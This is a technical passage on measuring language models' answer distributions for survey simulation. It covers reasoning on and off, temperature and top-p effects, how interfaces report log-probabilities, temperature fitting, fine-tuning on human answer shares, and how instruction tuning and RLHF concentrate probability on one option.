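*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) provides indirect evidence from models that grade other models' outputs. It averages the possible grades, weighting each by its token's probability. With this average, judging without chain-of-thought was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. The reasoning may have concentrated the probability on one grade, leaving less information in the average, or it may simply have led to worse judgements.

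### Qwen 3 with reasoning on and off

Ahnert and colleagues tested two dedicated reasoning models, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B, with their reasoning switched on and off. The models predicted the answers of individual respondents in four political surveys.

In the study, token-based methods gave especially many invalid answers with reasoning models, even though they used the first token after the reasoning. A likely cause is that the reply after the reasoning, like an ordinary reply, can begin with a sentence or formatting instead of the answer.

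Reasoning did not consistently bring the answers closer to people's. The table shows how much turning reasoning on changed the distance from the human distribution, calculated from the study's regression coefficients. A negative number means reasoning improved the match. The distance is total variation for the three election surveys and 1-Wasserstein for the Pew survey.

| Survey | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 32B |
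|---|---|---|
| US election study, 2016 | −0.042 | +0.021 |
| German election study, 2017 | −0.033 | +0.043 |
| German election study, 2025 | +0.032 | +0.080 |
| Pew survey, 2021 | −0.009 | −0.011 |

The smaller model came closer to people's answers in three of the four surveys, and the larger one moved further away in three. The coefficients cover all eight ways of obtaining answers but exclude runs with more than 10 percent invalid answers. Token-based readings of reasoning models often failed, so this exclusion may have left mainly the runs in which the readings worked well.

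The study also compared answers with and without written reasoning in all ten model configurations. In three of the four surveys, the groups' answers were closer to the human distribution when the required format made a model write its reasoning before choosing an option than when it only chose. The changes were again small, at most about 0.03.

None of these figures directly measures narrowing, because a distance can also change when the answers move towards a different option. The figures are less affected by noise from individual reasoning texts than single-question readings are. Ahnert and colleagues averaged the predictions for all the respondents in a group, each made with its own reasoning, so the differences between texts partly cancelled out. They used only the reasoning that Qwen 3 produces by default, and suggest that more structured reasoning might do better. It would also have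 to justify the extra computing time, since the reasoning models needed orders of magnitude more time per answer than token-based methods did with ordinary models.

### When the provider hides the reasoning

Some companies don't show users the reasoning text, but researchers can still use the combined estimator if the interface returns log-probabilities for the visible answer. Each request generates a new hidden reasoning text, so they can average the answer probabilities over many requests.

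An interface that returns only the chosen token's log-probability is less useful when the model reasons before answering. If the model answers immediately, the value gives the option's overall probability, but after reasoning it applies only to that one reasoning text. In the 70–30 example, the returned probabilities would average 0.98, even if only 3 percent of texts led to A. With two options and no probability on other tokens, the researcher can subtract the returned probability from 1 to get the other option's probability, then average each option's probability across texts. With more options, it is simpler to count the answers.

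Counting answers is also the only option when the provider returns no log-probabilities. If the reasoning usually settles the answer, counting loses little precision, since 105 counted answers are as precise as 100 probability readings in the example. But the counts can't show where the variation comes from. A model that gave B a probability of 0.696 after every reasoning text would produce the same counts as one whose reasoning supported B 70 percent of the time and A the rest. A researcher studying how the model reaches its answers would need the probabilities, or at least a way to draw several answers after the same reasoning.

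Turning reasoning off may make log-probabilities available again, as one user reported for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it changes the distribution being measured. Before using those probabilities to estimate the reasoning model's opinion distribution, a researcher should compare them with answer frequencies from repeated sampling with reasoning on.

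## What temperature and truncation do to each estimate

A repeated-sampling estimate depends on the sampling settings as well as the model and the prompt. Studies that sample the same model at temperatures 0.7 and 1 estimate different distributions, and an interface may return log-probabilities computed at a third temperature. A researcher can convert between temperatures with a short formula when each answer is a single token, but not when answers are longer.

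### The temperature formula

Temperature $T$ divides every logit before the softmax. A token's logit equals its log-probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so dividing by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) writes the same formula with $\beta = 1/T$, the inverse temperature. With this formula, a researcher who has only log-probabilities can compute the distribution at any temperature. A researcher who needs only the shares among the options can sum over the option letters alone. The table applies the formula to the four-option example.

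| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, $T = 0.5$ | 0.004 | 0.970 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| Model, $T = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Model, $T = 2$ | 0.138 | 0.552 | 0.223 | 0.087 |
| People | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

B is 16 times as likely as A at temperature 1, 256 times at 0.5, and 4 times at 2. The formula also explains the 300 identical answers in the study of travel destinations. At temperature 1, Llama-3.3-70B chose Chicago O'Hare over Chicago Midway by about 32 to 1. A temperature of 0.2 raises that ratio to the fifth power, about 35 million to 1, if a single token decides between the two airports.

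Temperature changes the average answer too. With A to D scored 1 to 4, the model's mean is 2.02 at temperature 0.5, 2.12 at 1 and 2.26 at 2, while the human mean is 2.10. At temperature 2 the shares are closer to the human ones, but the mean is further away. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that lowering the temperature increased the error in predicted survey responses with every prompting method tested. A temperature of 0.3, used in an earlier study, did worse than the models' default.

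Raising the temperature also makes invalid answers more common, because unlikely tokens gain the most and make up most of the vocabulary. Suppose the option letters have a valid mass of 0.98, and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.02 equally. At temperature 2, the valid mass falls to 0.26. The shares among the letters are still those in the table, but about three in four completions now begin with another token. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that in survey simulations, several questions got nearly the same answer every time at low temperatures, while more of the answers were invalid at high ones. The study used 0.9 and reports that its broader conclusions held at other settings.

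### Top-k and top-p

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before each token is sampled. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Truncation can delete minority opinions. In the four-option example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only B and C, whose probabilities sum to 0.93, and rescales their shares to 0.86 and 0.14. A and D will never appear in the samples, although 40 percent of people chose one of them. A top-p of 0.95 would keep A and delete only D.

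Drawing more completions can't reveal that truncation has removed an answer. If the model gives answer A a 5 percent probability before truncation removes it, A will never appear in the sample. After 100 completions, the usual 95 percent upper limit on A's probability is 3 percent, which is below the original 5 percent because the limit applies only to the truncated distribution.

The effect of top-p also depends on the temperature. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, applies the temperature first and then truncates. With a top-p of 0.9, it would keep A, B and C at temperature 2 but only B at 0.5. Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because temperature doesn't change their order. But top-k ranks all the tokens in the vocabulary, so a top-k of 4 may keep "The" and "I" and delete two of the option letters. A researcher who wants to sample the model's full distribution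 should set top-p to 1 and turn top-k off.

### When an answer has several tokens

The software applies temperature separately at each token. *NICE FACT* (2026) gives the log-probability of a whole sequence at temperature $T$, which for an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens is

$$\log P(a; T) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{z_{t,a_t}}{T} - \log \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_{t,j}/T}\right)$$

where $z_{t,j}$ is the logit of token $j$ at position $t$. The second term rescales the probabilities at each position, and it depends on every token that could have come next. Raising the whole answer's probability to the power $1/T$ leaves these terms out, so it generally gives the wrong result.

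Suppose a model answers in words. Its first token is "Very" with probability 0.4 or "Not" with probability 0.6. After "Not", the next token is "too" with probability 0.55 or "at all" (treated here as one token) with probability 0.45. The rest of each answer is certain.

| | Very enthusiastic | Not too enthusiastic | Not at all enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| $T = 0.5$, formula applied to whole answers | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
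| $T = 0.5$, as the software samples | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

"Very enthusiastic" is the most common answer at temperature 1, but "Not" is the most common first token. Lowering the temperature makes "Not" more likely, which changes the top answer, and greedy decoding would always give "Not too enthusiastic". The top answer can't change this way when the options are single tokens.

The exact calculation is possible if the researcher has enough of the model's log-probabilities. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024), for example, scores adjectives such as "sophisticated", which its model splits into four tokens. Converting such a score to another temperature requires the log-probabilities of the complete vocabulary at each of the four positions, so a list of the top 20 tokens isn't enough.

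Researchers cannot use this calculation when the model reasons in writing before it answers. They have to sample again at the new temperature, because temperature changes which reasoning texts the model writes as well as the final choice after each one. In the earlier example, 70 percent of the texts argued for B. Applying the formula to the answer token would change only the 0.99 and 0.01 at the end of each text, not the 70 percent, which depends on hundreds of earlier draws.

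### Log-probabilities before or after temperature

An interface may return log-probabilities computed from the original logits or from the logits after temperature and truncation. If a study samples at temperature 2 and the interface returns the original values, then in the four-option example sampling will put B at 0.55 and the log-probabilities will put it at 0.80, even though neither estimate is wrong.

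vLLM's user guide documents the choice. By default, the current version returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before temperature and any penalties. A setting called `logprobs-mode` can switch to processed values, which include temperature, top-k and top-p. A comment in the source code notes that the older engine, V0, used the logits after temperature. A script written for V0 can therefore produce a different token-probability estimate on the current version with the same model, prompt and temperature.

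Two other behaviours of vLLM can mislead researchers. It computes the raw log-probabilities before it applies a list of allowed tokens, so a researcher who uses that list to restrict the reply to A, B, C and D still receives unrestricted values and has to renormalise them. The advantage is that the researcher can still see the total probability of the valid answers. When the temperature is 0, vLLM skips the division by $T$, so even the processed log-probabilities show the distribution at temperature 1, although the sampled answer is always the same.

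OpenAI's API reference is less explicit. It allows temperatures from 0 to 2 and up to 20 log-probabilities per position, but doesn't specify whether the log-probabilities are computed before or after temperature is applied. A personal blog post, *Playing with Temperature and Top-p in Open AI's API*, reports that neither temperature nor top-p affects the returned log-probabilities. A reply in the forum thread *Is there a way to receive the top_p probabilities?* likewise reports that the list can include tokens that top-p excluded from sampling. Both are users' reports, and OpenAI can change how the API behaves.

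To find out which values an interface returns, a researcher can send the same prompt at temperatures 1 and 2 and subtract C's log-probability from B's each time. In the four-option example, the difference is 1.82 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, it stays at 1.82 if the interface returns values from before temperature is applied, and halves to 0.91 if it returns them from after. The test works even if the interface lists only some tokens, as long as B and C are among them.

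If the log-probabilities were computed before temperature was applied, the formula can convert them to the temperature of the samples. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for ratings from 0 to 5, using one set of log-probabilities to cover a range of temperatures, and plots the results alongside 50 sampled answers per question at various temperatures. When a digit is missing from the top 20 tokens that OpenAI returns, the study assigns it the lowest log-probability in that list. This substitution rarely matters at temperature 1, but high temperatures magnify its effect. Suppose one option has nearly all the probability and another has a true probability of 0.00000001, which is replaced with 0.00001. At temperature 5, the second option's share should be 2 percent, but the substitution makes it 9 percent.

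Reasoning models may not let a researcher read log-probabilities or set the temperature. OpenAI withholds the log-probabilities. According to a help page from Braintrust, which makes tools for developers of AI applications, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards accept a temperature only with reasoning switched off, and the original GPT-5 models don't accept one at all. The researcher can then only count answers sampled at a temperature the company has chosen.

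### An early test on offensive language

Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, compared both estimates at three temperatures. They noted that several earlier studies, including OpinionQA, had not reported the temperature they used. They asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo whether texts were hateful, abusive or offensive, and told it to answer only "yes" or "no". They used 101 texts from each of three datasets, querying the model ten times per text at temperatures of almost 0, 0.8 and 2. Because the log-probabilities varied somewhat between requests, they averaged those over ten repetitions too.

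The table shows the average total variation distance between the model's answers and those of human annotators. The second column is the share of texts in the full dataset on which all annotators agreed.

| Dataset | Full agreement | Sampling, T ≈ 0 | Sampling, T = 0.8 | Sampling, T = 2 | Log-probabilities, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | 69% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| ConvAbuse | 86% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
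| MD-Agreement | 42% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The distances computed from samples changed with temperature, while those computed from log-probabilities stayed the same to two decimal places. Both should have changed if OpenAI had applied temperature before computing the log-probabilities, so the result supports the users' reports that it did not.

Pavlovic and Poesio conclude that sampling at higher temperatures matches human judgements better. The table supports this mainly for MD-Agreement, where annotators disagreed most. For ConvAbuse, where they nearly always agreed, temperature 2 gave the worst match because it added disagreement that the annotators didn't have. The change for HS-Brexit is no larger than sampling noise. The human distributions were also coarse, since most ConvAbuse texts had only two or three annotators. The best temperature for this task may not suit survey questions,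 because judging whether a text is offensive differs from answering an opinion poll, and Pavlovic and Poesio prompted the model to act as an expert annotator.

### Fitting a temperature to human answers

If a model's answers are too concentrated, a researcher can look for the temperature that brings them closest to the human answers. In the four-option example, a temperature of about 2.2 minimizes the 1-Wasserstein distance, reducing it from 0.48 to 0.18. The fitted distribution is (0.15, 0.52, 0.23, 0.10).

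The fitted temperature depends on the distance used to fit it. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer that people do give. Minimising the divergence of the model from the human distribution gives a temperature of about 3.9 and shares of (0.20, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15). A study should therefore report which distance it used.

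Neither fit matches the share of people who chose A. More people chose A than C, but the model gives C a higher probability than A, and $p^{1/T}$ preserves the model's order at every positive temperature. When the model's most probable answer isn't the one most people chose, fitting the temperature can do little more than make its answers more even. If people split 80 to 20 in favour of A and the model splits 80 to 20 in favour of B, raising the temperature keeps reducing the distance between them, but at best it brings the model to an even split.

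A very large gap between the top two options causes a different problem. Suppose that B leads A by 14 logits, odds of about 1.2 million to 1, and that people split 60 to 40 in favour of B. The model ranks the two options correctly, but matching the human split requires a temperature of about 35. In the four-option example, this temperature would give (0.24, 0.27, 0.25, 0.24), which removes nearly all the differences between the model's probabilities. One temperature therefore can't suit both questions. Such large gaps are common in models that have been through instruction tuning and RLHF.

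Interfaces that cap temperature at 2 make this worse for sampling. If one of two options has a probability of 0.9999 at temperature 1, it still has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 2. This may explain why *Expressing Social Emotions* found almost the same distributions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, with most answers clustered on the same one or two points of the scale.

Changing the prompt can increase the spread of answers more than raising the temperature does. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured the entropy of answers to six questions with five options each, where the maximum is 2.32 bits. People's answers averaged 2.20 bits, and those of a model simulating nobody in particular averaged 1.24. Giving the model a profile based on one other questionnaire raised its average to 2.01 at the same temperature, and no increase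 in temperature had a comparable effect. Entropy measures only spread, so an increase doesn't show that the right options became more likely.

Even a good fit would not mean that the model's randomness has the same source as human disagreement. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) attributes differences between people to their perceptions, culture and context, while temperature only changes the spread of one model's output. That study pools ten completions from each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and also reports each temperature separately. The separate figures are easier to interpret because a pooled figure depends on which temperatures the researcher included. In the four-option example, pooling these four would give B a share of about 0.93.

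Fitting a temperature also requires human answers, which a researcher simulating a survey may not have. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) fitted a separate temperature for each model and each set of exam questions, using the same human data it then used to evaluate the models, and describes the result as a best case. A fair test of fitting would choose the temperature on some questions and measure the distance on others.

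### Training the probabilities instead

Training can reorder options, which temperature can't. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on OpinionQA. He used 70 percent of 1,506 questions for training, 15 percent for choosing the best version and 15 percent for testing. The training minimised the cross-entropy between the human shares $P$ and the model's probabilities $Q$ for the answer letters:

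$$L = -\sum_x \sum_{v \in V_x} P(v \mid x)\,\log Q(v \mid x)$$

Here $V_x$ is the set of letters for question $x$. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares.

Jo compared this with two ways of fitting a temperature. One used a single temperature for all questions, chosen on the training set. The other fitted a separate temperature to each question's human answers, with a maximum of 10 because the best temperature can otherwise rise without limit when the model ranks the options in the wrong order.

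| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| A separate temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned model, training questions | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model, test questions | 0.13 |

Jo writes that the fine-tuned model beat temperature scaling. It clearly beat the single temperature, but the separate temperatures came slightly closer to the human answers. The separate temperatures had an unfair advantage because they were set using the human answers to the same questions being scored. The fine-tuned model had never seen those questions, so its nearly equal result is the stronger one.

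In a further experiment with additional Pew data, training on one topic improved the match on almost every other topic. Jo takes this as a sign that the topics are related, but some of the gain may come from the model learning to spread its probability differently over the letters, which could improve the match on every topic. Applying a single temperature lowered the distance from 0.22 to 0.17 without any information about topics.

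Jo also trained the model on questions from *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. These open answers were harder to handle. Ideally, he would have counted many sampled answers, but "umbrella" and "parasol" may need to count as one answer, so he used the two substitutes mentioned earlier, which were a calculation over the known human answers and 100 sampled words per question.

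The first calculation includes only the answers that people gave, and the original model put almost no probability on those. The total variation distance is therefore about 0.5, which is half the sum of the human shares. It would be close to 1 if the calculation included the model's probability on all other answers. As a result, the fine-tuned model's average of 0.45 looks like a small improvement, although its total probability on the answers people gave had risen noticeably.

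For the second, Jo sampled at temperature 1 with a top-k of 6, grouped the words by meaning, and matched the groups to the human answers. He used sampling to find the answers, then computed each group's share by adding up the token probabilities of its answers and rescaling the totals to sum to 1, instead of counting samples. He chose a top-k of 6 because questions often have at most six answers, but the limit applies to each token, so it can remove a rare answer at its first token and still allow more than six different answers. After training, the average distance on test questions was 0.67, an improvement of 0.07. The model still produced none of the human answers on about 20 percent of test questions, compared with 30 percent before training.

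Training a model on letter probabilities changes its sampled answers when each reply is a single letter, because the counts of letters sampled at temperature 1 from the same prompt must follow the new probabilities. The training may not change sampled prose. Jo asked the original model and the OpinionQA-trained one eight open questions, including what they thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, and generated 100 replies to each. He saw no discernible difference between the two models. The training did make the model less certain and less accurate on unrelated multiple-choice questions, in almost all of the 15 exam topics shown. Training on *Family Feud*, which taught the model to write whole words and then stop, did change its prose. Its replies became shorter, it broke off about one story in three, and its jokes often lacked a punchline.

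These results suggest that a model can learn to match the distribution of people's multiple-choice answers without changing what it writes about the same issues. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model with a billion parameters and an informal reading of its replies to eight questions, only two of them about political issues. A drop from 90 to 80 percent in the share of replies favouring universal healthcare could easily have been missed. Detecting such a shift would require sampling written answers to more opinion questions before and after training, and classifying each answer by the position it takes.

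## How instruction tuning and RLHF change the distribution

Jo trained a model to match the shares of people who chose each answer. Chatbot developers train for a different purpose, and their training usually sharpens the opinion distribution, concentrating the probability on one or two options. They start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests paired with suitable responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to produce responses that earn a high reward, a score learned from people's preferences between responses. Both steps change the model's probabilities, so they affect both token-probability estimates and repeated sampling.

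### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers often say that this training harms a model's calibration, but the word has two meanings. Usually it means that a model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. In survey research, it can also mean that the probabilities match the share of people who choose each answer.

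A model can be calibrated for correctness without matching the distribution of human answers, or the reverse. Suppose 60 percent of people answer each question in a quiz correctly. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and is right 99 percent of the time, is calibrated for correctness but is 39 percentage points above the human share. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 on every question matches the human share, but its top answer is always right, so 0.60 understates its accuracy by 40 percentage points.

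Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the first meaning doesn't apply to them directly. A researcher could count an answer as correct if it matches that of a randomly chosen respondent, but this is a weaker test than matching the distribution. If 20 percent of people agree with one statement and 60 percent with another, a model that gives "agree" a probability of 0.40 both times matches the average level of agreement but is wrong by 20 points on each statement.

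*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the probabilities models gave their answers with how often those answers were correct, using practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55 percent of the time. A model as well calibrated as GPT-4 was on these exam questions could still put 0.96 on one side of an issue that divides the public evenly.

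The best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training (instruction tuning, RLHF and similar steps) is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The pre-trained model's probabilities on exam questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match became much worse after post-training.

Later studies of smaller models suggest that preference training harms calibration more than instruction tuning does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the base Mistral 7B model with an instruction-tuned version and a version that had both instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without first training a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The study's explanation is that pre-training and instruction tuning use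 a proper loss, one that is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, while DPO does not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods compared.

Tuned models can be poorly calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's stated probability and its accuracy) of 21 percent for GPT-4o and 25 percent for a version of Llama-3.1-8B with instruction tuning and DPO. A correction based on the confidence of a pre-trained model reduced these figures to 7 and 5 percent. This makes a model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right, but the correction uses no data on how people's opinions divide, so it can't be expected to produce the human distribution on an opinion question.

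### One response per prompt

Instruction tuning normally shows the model one response to each prompt. If the response is option $k$, the loss is $-\log q_k$, where $q_k$ is the model's probability for that option. This is the loss Jo used, with the human shares replaced by 1 for option $k$ and 0 for the others. For that one example, the loss is lowest when the model gives option $k$ a probability of 1.

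This doesn't necessarily make the model certain, because it learns from many similar prompts at once. If people drawn at random from the population in the four-option example wrote the example responses to opinion questions, about 40 percent would choose B, 30 percent A, and so on, and the average loss would be lowest when the model's probabilities matched those shares. If the writers instead followed a guideline that favoured B, or if another model that always chose B produced the examples, the average loss would be lowest with all the probability on B. Repeated training on the same examples could also sharpen the distribution, since the model may memorise the single response to each prompt.

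*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports the view that the data matter more than the format. The study found that fine-tuning on examples is not inherently biased towards mode collapse, where outputs vary less than they should, or over-dispersion, where they vary more, and that it can raise or lower a model's diversity to bring it closer to the target. But the target in such an experiment is a varied set of outputs, while many examples in an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset are tasks such as arithmetic or translation, where one answer or a few are clearly best. A model may carry the near-certainty it learns from these tasks over to survey questions.

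### What the reward does

RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, typically the instruction-tuned model from which the training started. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\rho_i$ is the reference model's probability for response $i$, $r_i$ its reward and $\pi_i$ the new probability, the training tries to maximise

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \beta \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i}$$

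The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best distribution, add the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, with multiplier $\lambda$, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ to zero:

$$r_i - \beta\log\frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

The last two terms are the same for every response. Solving for $\pi_i$ and rescaling gives

$$\pi_i = \frac{\rho_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j \rho_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

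When each response is a single option letter, this adds $r_i/\beta$ to the letter's logit. A small $\beta$ therefore magnifies small differences in reward.

Suppose the reference model's answer distribution in the four-option example exactly matches people's, and the reward for B is 0.3 higher than for each of the other three options.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
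| After RLHF, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.226 | 0.548 | 0.151 | 0.075 |
| After RLHF, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.035 | 0.931 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the reward multiplies B's weight by $e^{0.6}$, about 1.8, and B's share rises to 0.55. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the weight by $e^3$, about 20, and B's share rises to 0.93.

A reward advantage of 0.3 reflects only a slight preference. Developers commonly learn the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is $1/(1+e^{-d})$ for a reward difference of $d$. With a difference of 0.3, raters prefer B in 57 percent of comparisons. The raters may therefore be almost evenly divided, but even if the reward represents their division accurately, the best policy under that reward chooses B 93 percent of the time. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise but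 would not change this result.

The reward can also change how often a model refuses without changing the relative probabilities of its other answers. If the reference model declines to answer in 5 percent of replies, and declining has a reward 0.5 higher than choosing any option, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the tuned model will decline in 89 percent. All four options lose probability in the same proportion, so the opinion distribution excluding refusals does not change.

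The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training doesn't reach. Raters also mostly judge written replies to users' requests rather than multiple-choice survey answers, so any reward for B on a survey question is likely to be a side effect of preferences about other text. The example shows how easily sharpening can arise, but it can't be used to predict how much sharpening a particular model will have.

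### Typical text and preferred options

The raters may favour B because its text is familiar, rather than for its content. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse largely to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. They traced this tendency to findings in cognitive psychology and verified it in datasets of human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes evidence that raters tend to favour responses to which base models assign a higher likelihood, even among responses matched for correctness. If so, even a reward that represents the raters perfectly will be higher for conventional responses.

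A simple way to write such a bias is a reward of $\alpha \log \rho_i$, which is higher for responses that the reference model finds more probable. Putting it into the formula gives

$$\pi_i \propto \rho_i \, e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\rho_i} = \rho_i^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

The reward raises every reference probability to the same power. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 3, and (0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (0.27, 0.64, 0.08, 0.01). Sampling from the reference model at temperature 1/3 would give the same distribution, so sampling from the tuned model at temperature 3 recovers the original shares exactly.

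Temperature can't undo the preference for B in the same way. After RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, a temperature of about 5.4 brings B back to 0.40, but the other options are then 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18 instead of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The reward raised only B's logit, while temperature shrinks the differences between all the logits, including those the reward didn't change. The result is worse if the reward favours an unpopular option. The same advantage of 0.3 for D would raise its share from 0.10 to 0.69, and D would remain the top answer at every temperature.

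A researcher with access to both models can learn something about why tuning changed the distribution by plotting the tuned model's log-probabilities for the options against the reference model's. If typicality alone explains the change, the points for each question lie on a straight line with a slope above 1. A preference for one option moves that option's point off the line. Training probably combines both effects, and the slope may also vary between questions.

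### Sharp answers in 2023

In early evidence from survey questions, text-davinci-003 typically assigned a probability above 0.99 to a single option. To compare the model with the most common views of political groups, Santurkar and colleagues used temperature to sharpen each group's human distribution until it represented the group's most common answer. The model came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

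Judging by alignment scores, sharpening did not increase steadily with each new tuned model. For alignment with moderates, the base model davinci scored 0.792, and its tuned successors text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 scored 0.716, 0.763 and 0.705. The tuned model from AI21 Labs scored 0.804, just below the 0.810 of j1-grande, one of the company's base models. The difference between developers suggests that the details of the training matter more than whether it uses human feedback.

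Base models' near-uniform answers score fairly well even if the models have learned nothing about public opinion, so tuned models' lower scores don't prove that the base models had learned more about it. In the four-option example, choosing each option equally often scores 0.87, while always choosing B, people's most common answer, scores 0.77. The 0.99 probabilities are better evidence of sharpening than the scores are.

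Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, found similarly sharp distributions in an Anthropic model. They collected 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey and recorded the probability the model gave each answer option. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of people in the United States, 49 percent in Turkey and 83 percent in Russia chose that answer.

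Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country moved its probability to a different option but did not reproduce the country's range of opinion. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when asked how someone from Russia would respond. About 31 percent of Russians chose that answer, and 42 percent chose "morally acceptable", to which the model gave 0.5 percent.

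Durmus and colleagues connect the uneven probabilities to earlier findings that RLHF makes models less well calibrated. That is plausible, but their study can't confirm it because they tested only one model, trained with both RLHF and a related method called Constitutional AI, and did not compare it with its base model. The examples above also come from questions selected to illustrate high confidence, so they don't show how uneven the model's probabilities typically were.

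### Base and tuned models with a stated target

Jang and colleagues made the missing comparison in July 2026, mostly with a task other than answering surveys. They told a model which distribution its answers should follow, asked for one answer per completion, and counted the answers from 200 completions at temperature 1. When they asked GPT-4o for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, all 200 answers were A. When they reversed the probabilities, all 200 were B. When they asked for the numbers 1 and 5 half the time each, the model gave the same number every time.

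The token probabilities were just as concentrated. In the 70–30 task, A's logit was 14.75 higher than B's, odds of about 2.5 million to 1. With no stated target, the gap between the top two options was 6.5, so stating the target made the distribution more concentrated. No temperature that OpenAI's interface allows could turn a gap of 14.75 into a 70–30 split.

Jang and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions to see whether tuning causes the problem. The table shows the total variation distance from the target distribution, averaged over five tasks: a fair coin, a 70–30 split, an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5, and two uneven distributions over five options.

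| Family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that gave the same answer every time, choosing the target's most likely answer where there was only one, would score 0.54, so the tuned Qwen model's answers were about as concentrated as they could be. The base models were also unreliable, missing both uneven five-option targets by more than 0.20 in every family. Tuning helped on at least one task, where the tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of the 70–30 split and its base model was 0.15 away.

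Mistral's developers say they tuned their model with supervised fine-tuning, another name for instruction tuning, and without RLHF, so this kind of sharpening doesn't require RLHF. Further training alone doesn't seem to cause it, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pre-training on trillions of additional tokens without instruction data, scored 0.17, slightly better than the base model.

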